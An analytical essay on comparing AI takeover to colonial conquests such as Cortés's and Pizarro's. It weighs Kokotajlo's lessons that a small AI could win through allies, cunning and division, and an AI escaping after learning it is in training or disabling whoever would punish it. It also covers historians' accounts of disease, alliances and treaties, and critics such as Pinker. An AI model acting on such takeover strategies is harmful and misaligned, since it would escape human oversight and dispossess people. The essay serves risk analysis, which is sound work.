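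One commenter on an online forum also makes the outcome claim, in reply to people who find the history of technology reassuring. He argues that advanced AI would be less like a new tool than like a new intelligent species. He asks us to imagine Native Americans reasoning that basket weaving had worked out well for them, so the arrival of Europeans probably would too. The story is a good objection to treating AI as one more invention. It doesn't show that conquest is the right comparison, and the commenter says only that conquest is a less bad place to start. The person he was answering was happy to think of AI systems as a new species, but expected that a species people had designed would be less hostile than one that had evolved as a rival.

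Yudkowsky also makes the motive claim when he remarks that the labour of Native Americans wasn't necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land. He is more precise than Hawking because he says what the stronger side wanted and why trade might not have satisfied it.

### The weaker side can't tell what is coming

In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, a 2018 article for The Atlantic, former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger describes a conference talk about an AI program that was teaching itself to play Go. He began to wonder whether human history might "go the way of the Incas", who had faced a Spanish culture they found incomprehensible and even awe-inspiring.

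In Kissinger's article, the Incas stand for people who have lost the ability to understand their own world, which could happen to a society without military defeat or loss of land. He wasn't predicting a conquest, and he thought an AI was more likely to misinterpret its instructions than to turn on its creators, as AI does in science fiction. His other main worries were that AI would change how people think and that it would reach conclusions it couldn't explain to them.

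His last book, *Genesis*, came out in November 2024, nearly a year after his death. He wrote it with Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. A review on the blog Bayesian Investor (2024) reports that the book compares humanity's preparedness for AI with the Aztecs' preparedness for the conquistadors. That is close to the foresight claim, although people can be unprepared for something they see coming. The reviewer also credits the book with observing that people may become less of a target in war once they no longer affect who wins. If so, the Aztecs are an odd precedent, because Cortés had to defeat their warriors to take their capital.

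When the book came out, Schmidt used a different comparison, telling Axios (2024) that humanity could become "the dog" to AI's human. This is a claim about the outcome, but a milder one than Hawking's, because many dogs live quite comfortably even though they don't control their lives.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks AI will probably destroy humanity, makes the foresight claim most directly. When an interviewer asked him how it would happen, he replied that he could only say how he himself would do it. In the transcript published by The Singju Post, he compares people to squirrels, which know nothing about guns or traps and so couldn't predict how humans might kill them all. A superintelligence, he says, might similarly invent new weapons, poisons or physics.

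The squirrel example illustrates well why nobody should demand a detailed plan before taking the risk seriously. People could wipe out the squirrels in most city parks by methods no squirrel could anticipate. But they mostly don't bother, and squirrels remain plentiful, so being unable to foresee an attack doesn't show whether anyone wants to make one.

A critic attributes another comparison, "guns against sticks", to Yampolskiy and complains that it gets the source of the danger wrong. The critic argues that colonists fought over scarce land, while an AI has no hunger for resources and no goals except those people give it. That is an objection to the claim about motive, but "guns against sticks" is about who would win, and it could be accurate about that even if the critic were right about everything else.

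### A small force can win

Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) makes the most detailed use of the comparison. Kokotajlo, then a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, was answering an argument he had heard from Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, among others. In his summary, an AI that wanted to take over the world would need more power than the rest of the world combined. It would therefore have to start out about as strong as a major country or grow much faster than everyone else for a while, which could happen if AI suddenly started improving itself in one place. Grace and Christiano thought progress was more likely to be spread out.

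Kokotajlo replied with three conquests by small forces.

| | Cortés | Pizarro | Afonso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Aztec empire | Inca empire | Strategic ports around the Indian Ocean |
| Began | 1519 | 1532 | 1506 |
| European soldiers | About 500 at first | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Plague or civil war among the opponents | Smallpox, and a revolt by subject peoples | Both | Neither played a part |
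| Result | Capital fell in 1521 | Spanish dominance complete by 1572 | Plan complete by 1513 |

Cortés entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, as a guest and took the emperor hostage. He then had to leave for the coast because the Spanish governor had sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him. He defeated it and recruited the survivors. When the city rose against the Spaniards, they fought their way out with heavy losses, and Cortés returned the next year with a much larger army of local allies. Pizarro also seized an emperor after promising that he came in peace, and then ruled through puppet rulers. Afonso de Albuquerque, the Portuguese commander, fought opponents who also had gunpowder and, in several battles, more cannons than he did.

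Better weapons helped, but Kokotajlo doesn't think they are enough to explain the conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and sailed home, even though they would have known the country far better than he did. He guesses, noting that he isn't an expert, that the conquistadors were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had practised. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century taking ports and building forts around Africa.

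He draws four lessons, each with a counterpart for AI:

1. A force can win with a tiny fraction of the world's resources. The conquistadors won largely by finding allies, so a takeover by AI might look less like robots against humans than like one group of humans with AI advisers defeating another. By the end, the advisers might be in charge.
2. Its technology and cunning need only be somewhat better than its opponents'. An AI might manage without swarms of tiny robots, using better software for drones, hacking, military intelligence and propaganda.
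3. It can start out knowing very little. Cortés had heard rumours of a rich empire and learned the rest on the way. An AI that had only just worked out that it was in training, and then escaped, might also learn quickly enough.
4. It can be divided. Cortés was defying his superiors, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war with one another. So competition among AI systems might not save anybody.

Kokotajlo concludes only that a takeover by a small AI, in mildly favourable circumstances, is less implausible than people sometimes think. He says the cases are suggestive but prove nothing about AI. When readers objected that he had neglected disease, he limited his claim to times of chaos and disruption. He withdrew that limit after reading three long history books, though this doesn't show that historians would agree with him.

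Three cases may be enough here, because a single case disproves the claim that a small force can never take over a much bigger society. Kokotajlo also reports a small test of the pattern. He had never heard of Afonso, but predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that there would be someone like them around that time, and went looking. None of this shows how often small forces win, since people remember the expeditions that succeeded.

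Grace and Christiano could give a better reply. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés made his final assault with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. Spaniards therefore made up roughly one per cent of his side, or less, and the two armies may have been about the same size. Cortés started out weak, but by the final assault he was no longer outmatched. That fits the second half of the argument Kokotajlo was attacking, in which a small power has to grow very fast. The example also shows that a small power can grow without a leap in technology, by persuading other people to fight for it. This seems more worrying than the original picture, because plenty of people might help an AI if they expected to gain by it.

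The same campaign can also support a hopeful argument. Another essay on Cortés and AI, written with the help of GPT-4, points out that the Aztecs could have beaten him if events had gone slightly differently. Europeans were getting stronger in the Americas every year, so waiting would have been safer for Spain. Cortés attacked anyway because he wanted to conquer Mexico before somebody else did. To avoid being overtaken by rival systems, an AI might likewise attack people before it was strong enough, and lose. Under the capability claim, the weaker-looking side can win, and in an early war with a hasty AI that side could be humanity.

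The essay also suggests that AI systems might keep their promises to human allies, since Cortés's allies got substantial long-term benefits. But Kokotajlo says that the Spanish broke their treaties and took control of their allies too.

### One history, several dangers

In January 2026 the economist James Miller published an essay that pairs thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong with precedents from history, business and biology. He wrote it with extensive help from AI and says he couldn't have written it without that help. He counts this in favour of his case, because a current system could already help explain why its successors might be catastrophic.

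Miller's colonial examples illustrate more than one danger. In Mexico and Peru, a small force wins by making alliances, using terror and seizing a few important positions of control, such as the emperor himself. Like Kokotajlo's, these are claims about capability. Miller goes further, arguing that a superintelligence would have a far larger advantage in foresight than Cortés had and so could steer human institutions wherever its goals required.

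Australia illustrates the outcome claim. Settlers took the land, changed the ecosystems, devastated the Aboriginal population and largely disregarded Aboriginal institutions. Miller expects human wishes to matter just as little under a misaligned AI. In the Scramble for Africa, European states negotiated with one another over how to divide the continent and used its people and resources for their own industries. This comparison is mainly a motive claim, because it works only if an AI would want to divide up the world's matter and computing power in the same way.

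The East India Company doesn't fit any of the four claims neatly. It began as a trading firm and gradually acquired an army, the right to collect taxes and most of the functions of a state. Miller compares it to AI systems that companies and governments introduce to manage logistics, trade or finance, and that end up in control without a coup. This comparison is much closer to the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe than to Cortés's conquest.

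Miller also uses the Congo Free State, where the colonial administration forced people to collect rubber and ivory under brutal quotas. He worries that an AI might similarly keep large numbers of people, or digital minds, alive in misery because their suffering was useful. The Congo administration needed workers, whereas the settlers in Australia mostly wanted the land. An AI could hardly treat the same people as obstacles and exploit them at once, so anyone who uses these examples to forecast humanity's future has to decide which it would do.

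The essay covers so many cases that each gets about a paragraph, and its reference list contains no work of colonial history. That matters less than it might because Miller mainly wants to show that worries about superintelligence extend patterns people have seen before. He collected cases that ended in serious harm, so they can show that each kind of disaster is possible but not how common it is.

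### Different claims need different evidence

Each of the four claims, when somebody applies it to AI, calls for a different kind of evidence.

| Claim | Who makes it | What would support it for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Kokotajlo; Miller on Mexico and Peru | Tests of how well AI systems plan, persuade and break into computers, and of how well defences hold |
| Motive | Hawking, about aliens; Yudkowsky; Miller on Africa | Evidence about an AI's goals and about what is scarce |
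| Outcome | Hawking, about aliens; Schmidt; Miller on Australia | Meetings between strong and weak parties, including those the weak came through well |
| Foresight | Kissinger; *Genesis*; Yampolskiy | A record of how well people have predicted what AI systems do |

Suppose the AI on the plateau finds a fault in the dam's control system that would let it open the sluices tomorrow. The residents should fix the fault, but they can't infer from it whether the AI wants the water. Similarly, Cortés's cannons and allies help explain how he won, but we couldn't infer from them that he had come to conquer an empire.

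It doesn't work in the other direction either. An AI might want all 1,000 megawatts and be unable to get them. Or it might ruin the valley with waste heat while wanting nothing the residents have. The outcome claim would then be true and the motive claim false. The residents might fail to foresee the damage, or predict it exactly but be unable to stop it.

Evidence for one claim can still raise the estimated risk of disaster. Suppose a reader gives a 10 per cent chance that some AI will be able to take over, and a 20 per cent chance that an AI able to do so would want to. The chance of an AI that is both able and willing is then 2 per cent. If the reader raises the first figure to 50 per cent after reading Kokotajlo's essay, the combined chance rises to 10 per cent. The reader has good reason to be more worried, but the example of Cortés has not changed the 20 per cent estimate.

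Capability does affect how an AI would act on a motive it already had, because taking things is more attractive when winning is easy. Cortés, for example, might have settled for trade if he had expected to lose.

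## What decided the outcome of colonial encounters?

Since the 1990s, historians of the Spanish conquests have worked much more from documents in indigenous languages, and by their account most of the people who conquered Mexico came from Mexico. For most of the past five centuries, writers had asked how a few hundred Europeans defeated empires of millions. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024), a review of eight recent books, calls that question misleading because it accepts the conquistadors' own account of who did the fighting. The American historian William Prescott popularised that account in the 1840s.

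### Mexico and Peru

Cortés marched inland in 1519 with fifteen horses and a few hundred men, towards a city of perhaps a quarter of a million people. In the familiar story, he arrested the emperor Moctezuma within about a week of arriving and ruled through him for months. In *Burying the White Gods*, the historian Camilla Townsend (2003) finds this hard to believe, because the Spaniards relied on the city for every meal. She thinks Cortés arrested Moctezuma in April 1520, when the force sent to arrest Cortés himself had landed and he had little left to lose. Cortés had a legal reason to claim an earlier surrender, because the Spanish king could annex only territory that submitted willingly or lost a just war. It therefore helped him to say that Moctezuma had sworn loyalty before his people rebelled.

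When the city did revolt, its people killed 400 to 600 Spaniards on the causeways, along with at least 1,000 of their allies from Tlaxcala, a rival state. Smallpox reached the city that autumn and killed Moctezuma's successor. Nobody counted the dead, but modern estimates for central Mexico range from about a quarter to half of the population. Cortés came back in 1521 with his huge army of local allies and took the city after a siege of nearly three months.

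In Peru, Pizarro's 168 men met the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca in November 1532. Atahualpa had just defeated his brother in a civil war that broke out after an epidemic killed their father. Many historians think the epidemic was smallpox, but some doubt that smallpox had reached Peru so early, and any estimate of the death toll is close to a guess. Atahualpa brought several thousand attendants to the meeting, few of them armed. The Spaniards killed many of them and captured Atahualpa without losing a man. His army was camped nearby but withdrew, which Kokotajlo attributes to confusion and fear for the emperor's life.

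The Inca state survived Atahualpa's capture. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spanish had installed as a puppet, besieged them in Cuzco and destroyed four columns of reinforcements. Dyck, citing Alan Covey's history of the conquest, reports that Incas captured horses and made Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder. The last Inca stronghold held out until 1572.

### Weapons or allies?

Townsend puts technology first. Besides guns, her list includes steel blades and armour, horses, crossbows, ships, navigation tools and printing presses. Local archers could shoot six times as fast as a Spaniard could fire, but their arrows rarely got through metal armour, while Spanish shot and crossbow bolts went through cotton armour. After the Spaniards regrouped and fought for several weeks in open country, Cortés reported the first death in his company. His letters are self-serving, but no village chief on the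 other side could have reported losses that low. He called the small sailing ships he used on the lake around Tenochtitlan the key to the war.

Townsend explains the gap using Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997). Diamond argued that people in the Fertile Crescent could take up full-time farming early because they had protein-rich wild plants, such as wheat and peas, that made it worth the risk. Mexican farmers needed thousands of years to turn a wild grass with tiny seeds into maize. Settled farming leads to larger populations and more inventions, so Eurasia had a long head start that was not due to intelligence.

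Matthew Restall, whose *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) is probably the best-known recent book on the subject, gives weapons a smaller part. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, he thinks cannons were hard to move and gunpowder suffered in the damp, so the steel sword was the weapon that mattered. He combines it with four other factors. Disease weakened the Aztec and Inca empires. Their subjects were loyal to a town or city-state and saw no reason to defend an emperor. The Mexica, who ruled the Aztec empire, fought partly to take captives and had homes and families to protect, while the Spaniards fought to kill and had only their own lives to lose. Finally, the conquests were part of a wider age of expanding empires, including those of the Mexica and the Incas.

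The political scientist Jason Sharman goes further in *Myths of military revolution*, arguing that European expeditions elsewhere lacked the innovations that transformed war inside Europe. Before the Industrial Revolution, he thinks, Europeans expanded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to any state strong enough to hurt them. According to Times Higher Education's review of his 2019 book, *Empires of the Weak*, European traders in much of Asia and Africa depended on the goodwill of powers such as the Mughal and Chinese empires.

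Kaveh Yazdani, reviewing *Empires of the Weak*, thinks Sharman overstates his case. After the British East India Company won the battle of Plassey in 1757, it taxed Bengal heavily until it had more revenue than any other power in India. That money and its command of the sea enabled it to defeat Mysore, an Indian state that had put great effort into building a modern army and navy. Yazdani's example fits a pattern that should worry anyone thinking about AI, in which a fairly small force takes one rich province and uses the proceeds to take others.

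Townsend responds to historians who credit the allies by asking why the allies joined and why they stayed, though she agrees that the Spaniards would have starved or been overwhelmed without them. The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés at first. They made peace after he burned more than ten of their villages, one of them with over 3,000 houses, while his long-range weapons kept his own camp safe from reprisals. She thinks they could see that their families wouldn't survive many more such raids, and that ships could always bring more Spaniards.

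That explains why the Tlaxcalans stopped fighting Cortés better than it explains why they marched on Tenochtitlan with him. Stefan Rinke, one of the historians in Dyck's review, sees the city's fall as the culmination of a war among Mesoamericans, in which the Tlaxcalans and others used the Spaniards for their own ends. Both accounts can be true, since the Tlaxcalans had not defeated the Mexica before the Spaniards arrived, and the Spaniards could not have done so alone.

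Experience probably mattered too, as Kokotajlo guessed. Restall thinks taking a ruler hostage was standard Spanish procedure rather than a stroke of genius by Cortés. The Incas, as far as anyone knows, did not know what had happened in Mexico. But experience did not guarantee success. Pánfilo de Narváez, a veteran of the conquest of Cuba who had lost to Cortés in 1520, landed in Florida in 1528 and led about 300 men inland, of whom four survived.

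### The argument over disease

Matthew Barnett, summarising Kokotajlo's essay for a newsletter on AI alignment, objected that disease had destroyed the American empires and that technology and strategy had relatively little to do with it. He relied on Diamond among others, and cited estimates that Old World diseases eventually killed at least 90 per cent of the people of the Americas. He argued that a society with such losses also loses its chain of command and more or less stops existing, and that any group immune to the disease could then move in. He didn't think the conquests showed what a small lead in technology could do. He thought their lesson for AI was that people should study the danger of engineered pandemics.

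Kokotajlo replied that Cortés would have been heavily outnumbered even if disease had killed nine in ten of Tenochtitlan's troops. By his estimate, Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as the city had, so the defenders would still have outnumbered him a hundred to one. Smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, who made up nearly all of his army. Afonso de Albuquerque had taken ports around the Indian Ocean without help from disease. Barnett answered that seizing ports is a much smaller feat than overthrowing a civilisation.

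The key question is whether an army that loses 90 per cent of its people loses 90 per cent of its power or nearly all of it. Kokotajlo suggested looking at the Black Death, which killed at least a third of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, and correctly predicted that small bands of outsiders hadn't taken over kingdoms in the aftermath. But no fleet of strangers with unfamiliar weapons arrived in 1350 to attempt a conquest, so the comparison shows only that an epidemic isn't enough by itself.

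Barnett also pointed to Africa, where people had immunity to Old World diseases and Europeans conquered little of the interior until the late nineteenth century. But malaria and yellow fever killed European newcomers at high rates, so either those deaths or Africans' immunity might explain why Africa held out. Kokotajlo similarly argued that if disease kept Europeans out, then Africa isn't a case where better weapons and experience failed.

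In Mexico, Cortés had won over the Tlaxcalans and entered Tenochtitlan before smallpox reached the city, so smallpox can't explain how he got that far. It arrived before the siege, and may well have decided whether he won in 1521. Historians disagree about how much it mattered. Townsend thinks disease didn't decide the outcome because it weakened both sides. Restall puts it first among his five factors, and EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* says it helped break Aztec resistance. None of them supports Barnett's view that technology and strategy had relatively little to do with the outcome.

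Three histories led Kokotajlo to drop his caveat about times of chaos and disruption. One was Prescott's, and Dyck's essay is about getting rid of Prescott's influence. Kokotajlo was probably right that disease wasn't essential, but he should have kept some version of the caveat. Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war, Cortés found subject peoples who hated the Mexica, and Afonso relied on local quarrels to get allies, so these cases don't show how a small force would have fared against a united opponent.

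Disease did more to determine how many people died than who won, but it wasn't the only cause of death. On the Caribbean island of Hispaniola, Spanish officials counted about 60,000 native Taíno in 1508 and about 26,000 in 1514, four years before the first recorded smallpox epidemic. Other infections may have arrived earlier, but the Taíno were also dying of forced labour and hunger. According to an essay at History News Network, blaming germs for everything plays down the violence of colonisation and leaves out the peoples whose history doesn't fit that explanation. Infections also spread whether or not anyone wanted them to. An AI wouldn't carry smallpox by accident, so the death toll of the Americas is a poor basis for predicting the death toll of an AI takeover.

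### Encounters that went differently

Kokotajlo wrote that the conquistadors had few failures to weigh against their successes. Dyck's review includes at least two besides Narváez's in Florida. Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's captains, took an expedition to Ecuador in 1534 to seize the northern part of the Inca empire, but he lost many people in the snow of the Andes and found that a rival had arrived first. The Welsers, a German banking family, governed Venezuela from 1528 but had lost control of it by 1556. Both ventures still harmed local people. Alvarado's men plundered them on the way, and the Welsers traded them as slaves.

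The Mapuche of southern Chile had no emperor or capital for the Spanish to capture. They learned to ride and to fight cavalry. In 1598 they killed the Spanish governor, and within a few years had driven the Spanish out of every town south of the Biobío river. Spain recognised the river as a frontier in 1641. The Chilean army conquered the region between 1861 and 1883, by which time it had railways, telegraphs and modern rifles.

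Townsend believes that if Cortés had failed, a later expedition would have conquered the Aztecs anyway. The Mapuche don't refute her, since they also lost in the end, but they held out for nearly three centuries. Their resistance also fits Sharman's observation that opponents who used irregular tactics gave Europeans more lasting trouble than those who copied European armies. When an empire obeys one man, invaders can easily take it over by gaining control at the top.

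The Māori of New Zealand quickly obtained the Europeans' best weapons. In 1818 the chief Hongi Hika began using muskets to raid neighbours who still fought with wood and stone. He put his captives to work preparing flax, which he sold to Europeans for more muskets. Other tribes then had to buy muskets to defend themselves. The Musket Wars lasted until the late 1830s and killed many thousands of people, nearly all of them killed by other Māori. In 1835 two of the tribes invaded the Chatham Islands and killed or enslaved the Moriori, who had renounced fighting. By the time the British wanted large amounts of land, Māori fighters knew how to use guns, but their communities had already lost many people.

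Japan did best. It had known about European guns since the 1540s, had expelled the Portuguese in 1639 and had followed events abroad through the few Dutch traders it let stay. The Dutch warned it before Commodore Perry's American warships arrived in 1853. Japan had to sign unequal treaties, but its government survived long enough for reformers to replace it from within, build a modern army and get the treaties revised. By 1910 Japan had colonies of its own. One historian has wondered whether the Aztecs could have done something similar with better luck. Townsend finds this impossible to believe, and she is surely right that they had far less time. Only about two years passed between Cortés's landing and the siege, compared with three centuries between Japan's first sight of a European gun and Perry's arrival.

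Perry also wanted less. The United States wanted coal, trade, and help for shipwrecked sailors, all of which Japan could provide without giving up much territory.

### Did the newcomers want land or labour?

In *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006), the historian Patrick Wolfe argued that the treatment of colonised peoples depended on whether colonisers wanted their labour or their land. Settlers want the land, so the people living on it are in the way. His clearest evidence comes from how the United States defined race. The children of enslaved Black people added to a slaveholder's wealth, and American law and custom came to count anyone with a trace of African ancestry as Black. More Native Americans meant more claims on land that settlers wanted, and officials did not count people of mixed descent as Native.

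Wolfe used "elimination" to cover more than killing. Settlers could also move people to reserves, break up communally owned land, or take children away to be raised with a different identity. All of these reduced the number of people with a claim to the land.

| Place | What the newcomers mainly wanted | What happened to the inhabitants |
|---|---|---|
| Peru after 1533 | Silver and tribute | Forced labour and resettlement |
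| South-eastern Australia | Pasture | Settlers killed them or drove them off |
| Northern Canada | Furs | Most stayed on their land and trapped for the traders |
| Prairie Canada after 1870 | Farmland | The government moved them to reserves |
| Japan after 1853 | Harbours and trade | They kept their land and government |

The two Canadian rows involve some of the same peoples. The Hudson's Bay Company depended on their trapping, so it had good reason to leave them where they were. Within a generation, the government wanted the land for wheat, and their presence became an obstacle.

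Many colonies wanted both land and labour. White South Africans took most of the land partly because Africans who couldn't farm for themselves had to work for wages. Being needed as workers did not keep people safe. In Peru from the 1570s, the Spanish conscripted roughly 13,000 men a year for the silver mines of Potosí. On Hispaniola, individual Spaniards held their allotted workers on uncertain terms and, like the impatient ruler in Henry Thompson's model, had little reason to think about the next decade. They worked these people to death and then bought enslaved Africans to replace them.

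In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argued that Europeans settled in large numbers where they could expect to survive, and set up courts and laws that protected property. Where disease killed many Europeans, as in the Congo, few settled, and they built institutions for extracting wealth. Using estimated death rates among early soldiers, bishops and sailors in 64 former colonies, the economists found that places deadlier to Europeans tended to have weaker property rights and lower incomes in the late twentieth century.

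David Albouy, another economist, published a damaging critique of the data in 2012. He found that 36 of the 64 countries had death rates taken from other countries, and that the figures mixed soldiers in barracks with soldiers on campaign, who died much faster. Once he allowed for these problems, the link between settler deaths and property rights was no longer reliable. Acemoglu and his colleagues replied that the link held if they capped the most extreme death rates. The dispute is mostly about what makes countries rich today. Plenty of other evidence supports the claim that Europeans settled where they could live and extracted where they couldn't.

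But settler institutions protected the property of settlers. Australia and the United States rank as successes in the study, though in both countries the newcomers had taken the land from people whose own property rights the law mostly ignored. A settler society can therefore be prosperous and law-abiding even if the previous inhabitants fared badly.

### What happened to the treaties?

Colonial powers signed hundreds of treaties, often when they were too weak to take what they wanted. Some 500 Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840, when New Zealand had about 2,000 Europeans and perhaps 80,000 Māori. The English text gave Britain sovereignty, but nearly all of the chiefs signed the Māori text, which gave Britain something closer to governorship and promised the chiefs full authority over their lands.

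By 1858 settlers slightly outnumbered Māori, and two years later a war over land began. The government later confiscated more than a million hectares, and in 1877 a judge dismissed the treaty as "a simple nullity". This closely resembles the commitment problem that James Fearon described. The British may have meant what they promised in 1840, but within twenty years they could do better by breaking the promise, and nobody could make them keep it.

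In 1868 the United States promised the Black Hills of Dakota to the Sioux. Few settlers wanted the hills until an army expedition found gold there in 1874, and Congress took them in 1877. The balance of power had shifted only a little in those nine years, but the land had become more valuable.

Some of Spain's allies fared better than others. The Tlaxcalans kept their own local government and some exemptions and privileges for much of the colonial period, though the Spanish still ruled them. The Kaqchikels of Guatemala, who joined Alvarado against their neighbours, found Spanish demands so heavy that they rebelled against him twice.

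Yet the broken treaties later gave the losing side grounds for legal claims. Since 1975 a tribunal in New Zealand has heard claims under the Treaty of Waitangi, and governments have returned some land and paid compensation. In 1980 the US Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million for the Black Hills. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. The losing side got these results through the winners' own courts, and only after many of the winners' descendants had come to think their ancestors had done wrong.

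### An AI that wants the ground

An AI that needs land and electricity but has no use for anyone's work is in the same position as the Australian graziers. If it resembled them in other respects too, it would probably clear out the valley's residents. Whether it killed them or moved them up the mountain would depend on which took less effort and on whether anything restrained it. A reserve is safest on land that nobody else wants, but unwanted land can quickly become desirable, as happened in the Black Hills. An AI that kept inventing new uses for rock, sunlight and empty space might come to want nearly everything.

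The settlers were less dangerous than such an AI in one way, because they also needed air, clean water and a tolerable climate. However badly they treated the people they displaced, they had no reason to make the country uninhabitable for humans, so the survivors still had somewhere to live. In the 2023 census, nearly 900,000 New Zealanders identified as Māori.

Newcomers also tended to behave worse as they came to need the locals less. The Spaniards in Tenochtitlan depended on the city for their food, and in the 1840s Māori farmers fed much of Auckland. An AI that still relied on people to run its power stations might also behave well for a while, but that would not show how it would treat them once it had machines to do the work.

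This history supports a modest form of the capability claim. A small force with better technology and some experience can bring down a far larger state, provided that it can exploit divisions and recruit most of its army on the spot. Small forces did this in Mexico and Peru but failed in Florida, and for three centuries Europeans in much of Asia and Africa were too weak to attempt conquest on that scale. The historians give little support to the idea that superior weapons reliably win by themselves, but considerable support to the idea that local people will help an outsider against a neighbour they hate.

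Hawking's claim about the outcome of contact is too broad. Contact went very badly for the Taíno and the Aboriginal Australians, badly but more slowly for the Mapuche, and tolerably for the Japanese. It tended to end in dispossession where newcomers wanted the land, didn't need the people on it, and kept getting stronger. The AI in the resource argument fits these three conditions fairly well, but the argument assumes the first two, and colonial history can't show that an AI would meet them.

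## Does the comparison read human motives into machines?

Cortés wanted gold, rank and converts to Christianity, but a superintelligence might have no use for any of these. Several critics think that people who expect it to act like a conquistador are attributing human motives to a machine, often those of one particular kind of person.

### Drives that evolution gave people

The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the colonial analogy in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In his summary of the inference, people have domesticated or wiped out less intelligent animals, and technologically advanced societies have enslaved or annihilated less advanced ones, so a very smart AI would do the same to us. He compares this to worrying that jet planes, which already outfly eagles, will swoop down and carry off our cattle. He argues that intelligence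 is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and that the goal has to come from somewhere else. In his view, human intelligence comes with a taste for dominating rivals and amassing resources because natural selection is a competitive process. He knows of no law by which intelligent agents "must turn into ruthless conquistadors".

Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, complained that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He found it telling that so few technologists imagined AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone.

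The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made a similar case in their 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They compared intelligence to horns, which help an animal survive but don't make it want to dominate others. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they didn't need to evolve a survival instinct. Dominance also doesn't correlate closely with intelligence among animals. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for the chance to mate.

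Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, extends the point to emotions. In a 2015 essay for the website Edge, he observes that evolution gave people feelings as shortcuts. We feel hungry instead of calculating how many calories we need, and jealous instead of working out how raising somebody else's child would reduce our chances of passing on our genes. Nobody has designed such feelings into computers, so he concludes that it will never occur to them to turn on us.

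These critics are right that intelligence doesn't bring a lust for power, but most people who make the resource argument agree. Bostrom's view that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal is close to Pinker's. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, complains that Shermer's case has little to do with the problems AI safety researchers work on. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* similarly object that Pinker ignores instrumental convergence.

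Cortés presumably wanted gold largely for what it would buy, and an AI could likewise want energy for what it could do with it, even if it's hard to imagine a machine caring about rank or converts. Even Zador and LeCun's peaceable elephants will eat a farmer's maize without wanting to rule the farmer.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with the chess program Stockfish. It has no pride or temper, but it is very hard to take one of its pawns. It defends them because it searches for lines of play that end in a win, and losing a pawn usually makes winning less likely. A programmer could make a version that gives away a pawn or two once a win is assured, but that would take extra work.

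Stockfish only chooses chess moves, however. It doesn't buy more processors or try to stop its opponent from switching off the computer. So the example shows that a machine can compete hard for something without passion, but not that it would compete for land and electricity. Whether it would depends on what people train it to do and what jobs they give it.

Shermer also argues in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* that an AI could "want" to turn the world into paperclips only if it had emotions. But if wanting means steering reliably towards an outcome, the chess engine Stockfish does that without emotions. Shermer also quotes the science writer Michael Chorost, who thinks an AI that wanted anything would have to reckon with rewards and punishments, including punishments from us. Shermer means this to be reassuring, but an AI that expects punishment also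 has a reason to disable whoever would carry it out.

Pinker also considers an AI that harms people while following instructions. In one of his examples, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. He calls such stories self-refuting because they assume that engineers clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would foolishly put it in charge without testing it, and that an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains would be too stupid to understand what people meant.

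An AI could fully understand that the engineers didn't want a flood and still have no goal that gave their wishes any weight, so the point about stupidity doesn't hold. A commenter on Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) compares this to our attitude to evolution, which shaped us to leave as many descendants as possible, though learning this doesn't make us want to.

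Pinker's point about testing is better, since engineers do improve their products step by step. But he also wrote that he knew of no projects to build an AI with general abilities, and several large companies now openly aim to build one.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that takeover stories assume AI systems will be autonomous agents with unified goals, "just like us", and that it's then a short step to assuming they will be selfish and hoard resources. This criticism is harder to dismiss because the resource argument, though it doesn't require selfishness, does require consistent goals. An AI that fought for the dam one day and lost interest the next wouldn't be much of a competitor. Whether AI systems will be more consistent than that is a question about their behavior, which their lack of hormones doesn't settle.

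### Is the fear a self-portrait?

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI that is assigned to pick strawberries and covers the whole Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang argues that every technology start-up would like to behave this way, pursuing its goal single-mindedly, ignoring the consequences and destroying all competitors until it has a monopoly. He says a superintelligence might just as well be a kindly genie, or a mathematician who spends all its time proving theorems nobody can follow, but Silicon Valley imagines "no-holds-barred capitalism". He thinks Silicon Valley's fear of AI is sincere and reflects technologists' inability to see moderation as a virtue.

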